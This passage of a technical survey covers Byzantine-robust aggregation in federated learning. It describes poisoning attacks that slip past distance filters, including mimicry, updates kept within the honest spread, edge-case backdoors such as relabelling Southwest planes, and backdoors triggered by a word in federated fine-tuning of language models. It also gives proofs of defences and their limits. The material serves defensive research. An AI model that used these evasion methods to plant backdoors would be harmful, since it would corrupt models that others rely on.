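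In the image experiments above, the most damaging attack, out of a set that included one designed against DnC, lowered DnC's accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for the best of the older rules. DnC is guaranteed to remove malicious updates only if honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. On the handwriting task, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim that DnC has a substantial advantage when attackers cannot see the honest updates. Attackers can also shift their updates less, or add noise so that the updates are no longer identical.

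### Copying an honest client

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes a mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client. The copies are at distance zero from the original, so no distance score can distinguish the honest client from the clients copying it.

Copying an honest client does harm by giving its update extra weight. If 20 of 100 clients copy one honest client, its update counts for 21% of the average instead of 1%. The attackers move the average by B/K times the copied client's distance from h, which again gives the (B/K)ρ bound. When all honest clients have similar data, the difference between the copied update and h is mostly noise and changes direction every round. But if the copied client's data is consistently different, as a children's hospital's would be, the model keeps moving towards that data.

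Robust rules such as the median can make this worse. Suppose 45 honest clients send 0 and 35 send 1. Their average is about 0.44 and their median is 0. If 20 attackers copy a client that sent 1, the average of all 100 updates rises to 0.55, but the median jumps to 1. In the paper's experiments, all the robust rules lost accuracy under this attack, but only when clients' data differed.

The paper's remedy is bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the clients into small groups, averages the updates in each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. These are usually more alike than the individual updates, but one attacker can contaminate a whole group. With groups of two, 20 attackers among 100 clients contaminate about 18 of the 50 groups on average and 20 at worst, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs rises from 20% to as much as 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* proves this worst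 case for any group size and adds that bucketing cannot guarantee any reduction in heterogeneity in a given round, even without attackers. In its experiments, averaging each update with its nearest neighbours gave consistently lower errors than bucketing.

### Histograms within the honest spread

The (B/K)ρ bound also applies to the histograms of prediction errors that clients submit after training. The server combines these histograms only once, so a small shift cannot accumulate, but it can still matter.

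Suppose honest errors spread evenly over 100 bins, each client has 1,000 held-out examples, and 20 of 100 clients are malicious. If the attackers reported errors of zero, the combined 90% point would fall to the honest clients' 87.5% point, as calculated earlier. They can get the same result by spreading all their errors evenly below that point. Their histograms are then 0.038 from the honest reference, about as far as the farthest of 80 honest histograms would typically be. The filter offers no protection against this attack, although it lowers the combined 90% point by only 2.5 percentage points of the honest distribution.

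The filter is much more useful against attackers who report enormous errors to make the ranges too wide. If they have to stay within the honest radius of 0.12 calculated earlier, they can push the server's result only to about the honest 95% point. (These calculations are not in the papers on Rob-FCP or PRISM-FCP.)

### Backdoors on rare inputs

The attacks on training described so far mostly try to damage the whole model, which a server can notice by testing it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) study backdoors that affect only rare inputs, which they call edge cases. One of their backdoors makes an image classifier label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training set contains planes but none in that airline's colours, so the honest clients have no examples that would correct the error, and ordinary test images don't reveal it.

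A set of examples is a p-edge-case set if each input has probability at most p under the data distribution, for some small positive p. The attackers train on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. In the stronger version of the attack, they also keep their model within a fixed distance of the current shared model, so that a limit on update length does not affect it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 clients, selecting ten per round, with one attacker taking part every tenth round. When the attacker chose its distance limit carefully, the backdoor got past Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median, a limit on update length, and small amounts of noise added to the model. Krum strengthened the attack because it sometimes used only the malicious update. Attackers who trained on false data without limiting the distance produced longer updates, which both Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected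 on this task.

Krum and Multi-Krum also rejected honest clients with rare data, because a distance test can barely distinguish updates trained on correctly labelled rare inputs from updates trained on mislabelled ones. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of them, and Multi-Krum selected them only when several appeared in the same round. In a further test with 90 clients, one honest client had 588 additional pictures of planes from another airline. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the final model was poor at recognising that airline's planes.

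The attack weakens when honest clients hold more of the rare examples, because their training corrects the wrong label. But in these experiments, the backdoor remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of the examples.

### What the hardness results prove

Wang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons why backdoors are difficult to prevent or detect. The first concerns how far the parameters have to move. Suppose an attacker could make the network give the wrong answer on n rare inputs by changing each input by less than ε. Then, under certain conditions, changing one layer's weights by at most

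ε√n/s

has the same effect on the original rare inputs and leaves the outputs on all the ordinary training examples unchanged. Here s is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's activations for every example. With ε = 0.1, n = 100 and s = 10, the required change is at most 0.1, which could easily lie within the honest radius.

The theorem's main condition is that the activations of all examples, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent. This requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, so a training set of 50,000 images would need more than 50,000 units. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most networks, although the same attack may still work on them.

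The second result is about detection. The defender receives a network f made of rectified linear units, a standard kind of neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs, and has a function g that gives the correct output for every input. Deciding whether f and g are equal everywhere on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is now the number of inputs, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

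This result concerns the hardest cases, and it addresses a stricter question than a server needs to answer. It counts any difference between f and g as a backdoor, even an ordinary classification error. A server may still be able to find the backdoors that attackers actually plant. The result also does not cover comparisons of client updates.

The third result assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube. It states that some functions f and g differ only in a region of exponentially small volume, so with high probability no gradient-based search will find the difference. The proof sketch chooses the region where the average of the n inputs is at least 1/2, but that region is half of the cube. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument, because the volume is then at most e^(−n/8), or about e^(−98) for a digit image of 784 pixels. Both functions are zero outside the region,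 so their gradients there are also zero and can't guide a search toward it.

This proves that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by such a search, but the proof does not cover the Southwest backdoor, because real photographs are not uniformly distributed and planes in an airline's colours are far more common than one in e^98.

### Recent tests and language models

Later work has mostly confirmed that distance tests are weak against attackers who stay close to honest updates. In the 2025 experiments by Ergisi and colleagues described earlier, Krum did no better than guessing against such attackers. *FedGuard* (2025) argues that similarity-based defences do especially badly when some attackers send outliers and others imitate honest clients. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers, and ten of them send huge updates while the other ten use ALIE. A server that removes 20 clients,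 the correct number, removes the ten obvious attackers and ten honest clients. The ten remaining attackers then make up 12.5% of the average.

Language models are a harder case because a backdoor can depend on a single word. Clients usually take a model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it, training it a little further for a particular task. *FedGraph* (2026) studies attacks that make the model label a favourable film review "negative" if it contains a trigger word. Some variants need several trigger words together, and others respond to any one of several. The defence builds a graph of the relations between clients and uses it to combine their updates. Its overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, and the paper estimates it at 30–40% for 1,000 clients and a billion-parameter model.

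Graphs can also link more than two clients at a time. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) use such links and saved models from earlier rounds to find updates that conflict with the rest. Compared with existing defences, they report 1.21% higher accuracy, 13.34% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) and 44.08% lower semantic entropy (a measure of how inconsistent the model's answers are in meaning). All three figures describe the final model, so they do not show how many malicious clients the method identified.

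In the small language model that Behfar and Mortier trained in 2026, slow shifts tended to look more normal than honest training when judged by the distance between models. Identical malicious vectors can have this effect, as they do with Krum. Lowering the cut-off would not help in such a case, because the server would remove honest clients first.

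## What robust aggregation guarantees when some attackers go undetected

A server that cannot identify the attackers can still limit their effect on the model. Suppose 80 honest clients send values between 0.9 and 1.1 for some parameter, 20 attackers send whatever they like, and the server takes the median. At least 50 of the 100 values are at or below the median, and at least 50 are at or above it. Only 20 values come from attackers, so at least 30 on each side are honest, and the median must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker's value can be the median only if it falls within this range, where it does little harm.

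Other robust rules also rely on honest updates being in the majority and close together. A result close to most of the updates must then be close to honest ones. How close depends on how scattered the honest updates are, so the guarantees limit the error to a multiple of that scatter.

### Krum's convergence condition

Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, comes with a guarantee of this kind. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution around the true gradient g. If each of the d entries has standard deviation σ, a typical honest update is about √d·σ from g. Their guarantee requires K > 2B + 2 and

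η(K, B) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(K, B) = √(2 × [K − B + (B(K − B − 2) + B²(K − B − 1))/(K − 2B − 2)]).

For K = 100 and B = 20, the square brackets contain 80 + 33,160/58 ≈ 652, so η is about 36. The true gradient g must therefore be more than 36 times as long as the typical honest deviation. If it is 72 times as long, Krum's expected result differs from g by at most half of g's length, so their directions are at most 30° apart.

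The hard case in the proof is when Krum selects a malicious update. Suppose at most 20 of 100 clients are malicious. Each honest client's score covers its 78 nearest neighbours and leaves out 21 other clients. At least one of those 21 is honest, and it is at least as far away as any of the 78. So no distance in the score is larger than the distance between these two honest clients, even if some of the neighbours are malicious. Krum selects a malicious update only if its score is at least as low as the honest clients' scores, which keeps it near the honest updates.

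The condition is hard to meet. If the deviation for a single example is as large as the gradient, each client needs more than 1,300 examples per batch, because the deviation shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. As training approaches a good model, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the deviation usually does not, so any fixed batch size eventually becomes too small.

Part of the requirement comes from a loose proof. Krum selects one client, but the proof adds up an error term for every honest client Krum might have selected, so η is 14 for 100 clients even with no attackers.

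### Bulyan and errors in a few coordinates

Krum's guarantee limits the total length of the error but not how that error is distributed over the parameters. It therefore does not rule out the attack described earlier, which puts an error of 1,000 standard deviations of the honest updates into a single parameter.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in 2018 to prevent this. It adds a check on each parameter:

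1. Run Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until K − 2B updates have been selected.
2. For each parameter separately, find the median of the selected values and average the K − 4B values closest to it.

With 100 clients and 20 attackers, Bulyan selects 60 updates, at least 40 of them honest, and for each parameter averages the 20 values closest to the median. The median lies between honest values because at most 20 of the 60 are false. A false value can be among the 20 closest only if at least 21 honest values are at least as far from the median. Honest values are typically within a few standard deviations of their mean, so Bulyan discards a value with an error 1,000 times the honest standard deviation.

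Bulyan requires K ≥ 4B + 3, so 100 clients can include at most 24 attackers. It also does not stop attacks that add a small error to every parameter, because no single value looks unusual. This helps explain why ALIE succeeded against Bulyan in the experiments described earlier.

### Measuring error against honest variance

Later work replaced separate conditions for each rule with a common criterion. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that older robust statistics mainly asked whether the result stays finite, which says little about its quality. Let h be the average of the honest updates, and suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most R². They call a rule robust if its result F satisfies

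E‖F − h‖² ≤ c × (B/K) × R²

for some constant c, up to a stated share of attackers. The allowed error is zero if there are no attackers or if all honest updates are identical.

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a version without probabilities, called (f, κ)-robustness, where f stands for B. It is the condition behind the earlier limits on the cost of a wrong B̂, written here for a server that knows B. If V is the honest variance, the average squared distance of the honest updates from h, the rule must satisfy

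‖F − h‖² ≤ κV

for any K vectors and any choice of K − B of them as the honest group. (This κ is unrelated to Data and Diggavi's measure of heterogeneity.) For independent updates from the same distribution, R² is about 2V, so the two criteria agree up to a constant if κ is proportional to B/K.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not meet their criterion, because these rules can miss the honest mean even without attackers, as in the earlier example of rare digit classes. Suppose honest values are at least 1 and follow the density 3/x⁴. Their mean is 1.5, but their median is about 1.26. As more clients are added, the median of their values approaches 1.26 rather than 1.5.

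Differences between clients' data can make robust aggregation less accurate than averaging, even when every client is honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, 20 honest clients trained a digit-recognition model on unequal numbers of images per class. When each client also had its own mix of classes, accuracy was 98.8% with averaging, 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with the geometric median and 80.4% with the coordinate-wise median. When all clients had the same mix, every rule reached about 98%. Larger batches would not eliminate the difference in accuracy, because clients with different classes have different gradients however many images they use.

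Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping to meet their own criterion. The server starts from a guess at the honest average, such as the previous round's result. It shortens any client's deviation from that guess that is longer than τ to length τ, then adds the average of all the deviations to the guess. If the guess is right and no honest deviation exceeds τ, the B attackers among the K clients can shift the result by at most (B/K)τ.

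In general the guess is wrong, and the proof then needs c = 4,000 and at most 10% malicious clients. With exactly 10%, the guarantee allows an error of length 20R. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the error depends on the share of attackers, but not for estimating the error's size.

### How the main rules compare

*Fixing by Mixing* derives values of κ for four common rules. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists them with their constants. The table evaluates the formulas for 100 clients, with r = B/(K − 2B). No rule can have κ below r, as proved below.

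| Rule | Proven κ | B = 1 | B = 5 | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Lowest possible | r | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The geometric median minimises total distance, so each update pulls on it with the same strength however far away it is. This means 20 attackers cannot outweigh 80 honest clients by sending huge vectors. For the same reason, though, the median can differ from the honest average when honest updates are skewed to one side.

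Of the four, only the trimmed mean has a κ that approaches zero as the number of attackers falls. It deletes few values when B is small, whereas Krum's output has the noise of a single update even if only one client is malicious.

These results are much stronger than Krum's original condition. With 20 attackers, κ = 8 limits the error to √8 ≈ 2.8 times the typical honest deviation. A gradient about three times as long as that deviation is enough to make the result point broadly the right way, compared with 36 times under the original condition. We derived this comparison using the version of Krum that counts one more neighbour. None of the formulas for κ includes the number of parameters, but V usually grows with that number.

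The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean also take less computation than Krum, because their running times grow as Kd and Kd log K, respectively, while Krum's grows with the square of K.

### Spectral filtering

Spectral filters, such as DnC, use more information than κ does, because they consider how the variance is spread over directions. A group of attackers cannot shift the average far in one direction without increasing the variance in that direction. Suppose the server accepts a group in which a fraction p is malicious, and the malicious average is a distance D from the honest one. The variance along the line between them is at least p(1 − p)D², and the attackers shift the overall average by pD. If the accepted updates have variance at most λ in every direction, then

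shift² ≤ λ × p/(1 − p).

The filter therefore removes clients, or reduces their weight, until no direction has unusually large variance. In the earlier million-parameter example, the noise of 100 clients has a total variance of about 1, spread almost evenly over 99 directions, so λ can be as low as about 0.01. With p = 0.2, the shift is at most about 0.05. A rule with the lowest possible κ of 1/3 would guarantee only an error below about 0.58, because κ allows for all the honest variance to lie in one direction. (These calculations are not in the papers.)

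Heterogeneity can remove this advantage. If honest clients fall into two groups with different data, much of the variance in their updates lies in one direction, and the server has to accept a larger λ or discard honest clients.

Shi and colleagues list an error bound for Data and Diggavi's method, which uses a filter of this kind. The bound stays near the level of heterogeneity even when almost no client is malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* also criticizes such methods for needing time proportional to at least d², where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, a full covariance matrix has 10¹² entries. With the basic filter described here, a server with 100 clients could avoid building that matrix by finding the main direction from a 100 × 100 table of inner products between updates.

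### Averaging updates before applying a rule

A server can also reduce the variance among honest updates before it applies a robust rule. Bucketing with groups of s clients divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s but can multiply the malicious share by s. The server should therefore use the largest groups that keep the malicious share within the rule's limit. The proof requires that share to be below one half for the two medians and below one quarter for Krum.

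With these group sizes, the expected squared error is of order (B/K)R² for Krum and the geometric median. The bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d. If 5% of clients are malicious, Krum can use groups of four. If 20% are malicious, each group can contain only one client, so bucketing has no effect on Krum.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the K − B updates closest to it, including itself. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, each average covers 80 clients, and any two averages have at least 60 clients in common. This makes the mixed updates more alike without random grouping. If the rule applied afterwards has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

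8B/(K − B) × (κ + 1).

With one attacker among 100 clients, mixing lowers the coefficient in the proven error bound from 6.1 to 0.57 for Krum and from 4.1 to 0.41 for the medians. With 20 attackers, it raises Krum's coefficient from 8 to 18. Mixing improves the bound for Krum and the medians only if fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious, and it never improves the bound for the trimmed mean. However, a higher bound does not necessarily mean a higher error, and mixing did well in experiments with a larger share of attackers.

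Those experiments used digit recognition with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very different data at each client. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over five attacks. Averaging reached 98.0% without attackers.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
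| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but not the best result against every attack. Under the ALIE attack, for example, the geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy alone and 81.3% with mixing. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Even the highest worst-case accuracy was 19 percentage points below the accuracy without an attack.

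### Two cases that look identical to the server

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose 80 of 100 clients send the zero vector and 20 send another vector a. The server knows that exactly 20 clients are malicious. There are at least two possibilities:

- **The clients sending a are malicious.** All 80 honest clients sent 0, so the honest average is 0.
- **The clients sending a are honest.** Another 20 clients, all sending 0, are malicious. The honest clients sent 60 zeros and 20 copies of a, so their average is 20a/80 = 0.25a.

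The server receives the same vectors either way, so no rule that looks only at these vectors can identify the attackers in both cases.

Nor can any rule return the right average in both. If it returns z, the triangle inequality gives

0.25‖a‖ ≤ ‖z − 0‖ + ‖z − 0.25a‖.

The two terms on the right are the errors in the two cases. They add up to at least 0.25‖a‖, so at least one is 0.125‖a‖ or more. Choosing z at random does not help, because the expected errors satisfy the same inequality.

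The example also proves the lower limit on κ. If the clients sending a are malicious, the honest variance is zero, so (f, κ)-robustness requires the rule to return 0. It must also return 0 when those clients are honest, because it receives the same updates. A quarter of the honest clients then sent a, so the honest mean is 0.25a and the squared error is 0.0625‖a‖². The honest variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × ‖a‖² = 0.1875‖a‖². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives κ ≥ 1/3.

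The calculation is the same for other numbers. Let p = B/(K − B) be the share of honest clients that sent a. The squared error is p²‖a‖² and the variance is p(1 − p)‖a‖², so

κ ≥ p/(1 − p) = B/(K − 2B).

Nearest-neighbour mixing is also subject to this limit. A client that sent 0 has 79 others at the same point, so its mixed update is 0. A client that sent a has only 19 others at the same point, so 60 zeros fill the rest of its group of 80 and its mixed update is 0.25a. These two values are the two possible honest averages, and mixing does not identify which is correct.

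The server gets the smallest possible worst-case error, 0.125‖a‖, by returning the midpoint, 0.125a. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea by finding the smallest ball that contains the averages of all groups of K − B updates. The ball's centre minimises the worst-case error, and they judge a rule by comparing its error with the ball's radius.

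Here the ball has its centre at 0.125a and a radius of 0.125‖a‖. But if the clients sending a are malicious, they can move the centre as far from 0 as they like by making a longer, even though all 80 honest clients agree on 0. Cambus and colleagues therefore add conditions on the result, such as requiring each coordinate to lie within the range of honest values for that coordinate.

A bound on the honest radius r_b can rule out one of the cases. If the clients sending a are honest, some honest updates are ‖a‖ apart, so r_b is at least ‖a‖/2. If the server has an upper bound on r_b below ‖a‖/2, it can conclude that these clients are malicious. This is why the filtering conditions earlier in the report needed bounds on sampling noise, training error and heterogeneity to guarantee a correct answer.

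The same argument applies to histograms of prediction errors. Suppose 80 clients report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 20 report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The histograms are 0.245 apart, so any combined histogram is off by at least 0.031 in one of the two cases. Lari and colleagues assume that all honest clients share one reference histogram. This assumption can rule out the case in which honest clients report both histograms, but only when sampling noise and training error are too small to explain the difference.

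### What averaging over rounds can remove

During training, the server may be able to check over many rounds whether the honest clients keep differing. Suppose all honest clients draw from the same data, and each sends the update a in a random quarter of the rounds and zero in the rest, because some examples are rare. Over 100 rounds with the model held fixed, each honest client's average would be close to 0.25a, with a standard deviation of 0.043‖a‖. The honest variance would fall from 0.1875‖a‖² to about 0.0019‖a‖², which reduces the error bound given by κ by a factor of ten.

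If instead the same 20 honest clients have different data and send a every time, their average remains a, so more rounds do not help the server distinguish them from attackers.

The training theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* has a corresponding permanent error. Let G² be a bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' full gradients and their average. If clients compute gradients on all their data, some model from the first T rounds has a squared gradient length of at most

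4κG² + C/T,

where C depends on the starting model and on how quickly gradients change. The second term approaches zero with more rounds, but the first does not. When clients use small batches and momentum, the part due to noise also approaches zero, at a rate of about 1/√T.

Shi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of training methods, heterogeneity causes an error that further training cannot remove. They construct two training problems with different best models and a permitted aggregation rule that returns the same result for both. No method in the class can distinguish the two problems, so on at least one of them the final gradient has a norm at least on the order of √κ × G. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this bound is about 0.58G, up to a constant factor, even at the lowest possible κ.

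Noise does not add to this permanent error in their analysis, but it increases the work. To bring the remaining error down to ε on a strongly convex problem, whose error surface curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, each honest client must compute a number of gradients of at least order

κσ²/ε² + σ²/(K_b ε²),

where σ² is the variance of one gradient. The second term is the usual cost of averaging out noise and falls as more honest clients join. The first doesn't fall if the share of attackers stays the same. With κ = 1/3 and 80 honest clients, it is about 27 times as large as the second, ignoring constants.

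These bounds apply to the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. An earlier bound by Alistarh and colleagues assumes the best possible rule and identical data distributions. Its first term has (B/K)² in place of κ, which is 0.04 instead of 0.33 in this example. Shi and colleagues present methods that they say match their bounds up to logarithmic factors, but for strongly convex problems the results they list include extra factors that grow when the error surface curves much more steeply in some directions than in others.

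Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow heterogeneity to depend on the model. They replace G² with G² + c²‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the average honest gradient and c is a constant. This covers simple linear regression, where no fixed G may be large enough for every model. Up to constant factors, the squared length of the gradient after long training is

- κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κc²) without momentum;
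- κG²/(1 − κc²) with momentum.

Momentum removes σ² and leaves G². Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds by constructing a rule that makes the largest error κ allows in every round, always pushing towards the wrong model. These bounds are therefore also for the worst rule. With the lowest possible κ, however, the second formula becomes

B × G²/(K − (2 + c²)B),

which has the same form as a 2023 lower bound for every algorithm that they cite. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this is G²/(3 − c²), so the guarantee disappears as c² approaches 3. For Krum's proven κ of 8, it already disappears at c² = 1/8.

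Ruan and colleagues tested the two sources of error separately on digit recognition with 17 honest clients and no attackers. When clients had similar data and used one image per batch, robust rules did much worse than averaging, but adding momentum made them about as good. When clients had very different data and used 64 images per batch, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules remained worse than averaging. With four attackers, different data and small batches, momentum always helped but never closed the gap.

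Variance reduction, used in SAGA as described earlier, is another way to remove the noise. In *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, Fedin and Gorbunov (2023) have each client occasionally compute a full gradient and use it to correct the small-batch gradients it computes in between. They prove that training reaches the exact solution despite the attackers if the problem is strongly convex, all clients use the same dataset, and the batches are large enough.

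The batch size must be at least 144c(B/K) times the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, where c is now the constant in the robustness criterion. With 20% malicious clients, c = 1 and a curvature ratio of 100, the minimum is 2,880 examples. In the paper's experiments, smaller batches also gave good accuracy.

Heterogeneous clients can also reach an exact solution if one model is best for all of them. Their gradients may differ during training, but all become zero at that model, so G = 0 and the permanent error disappears as long as κc² is small enough. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* gives the example of models with enough parameters to fit every client's data. Adding parameters does not remove the conflict if the clients need different models.
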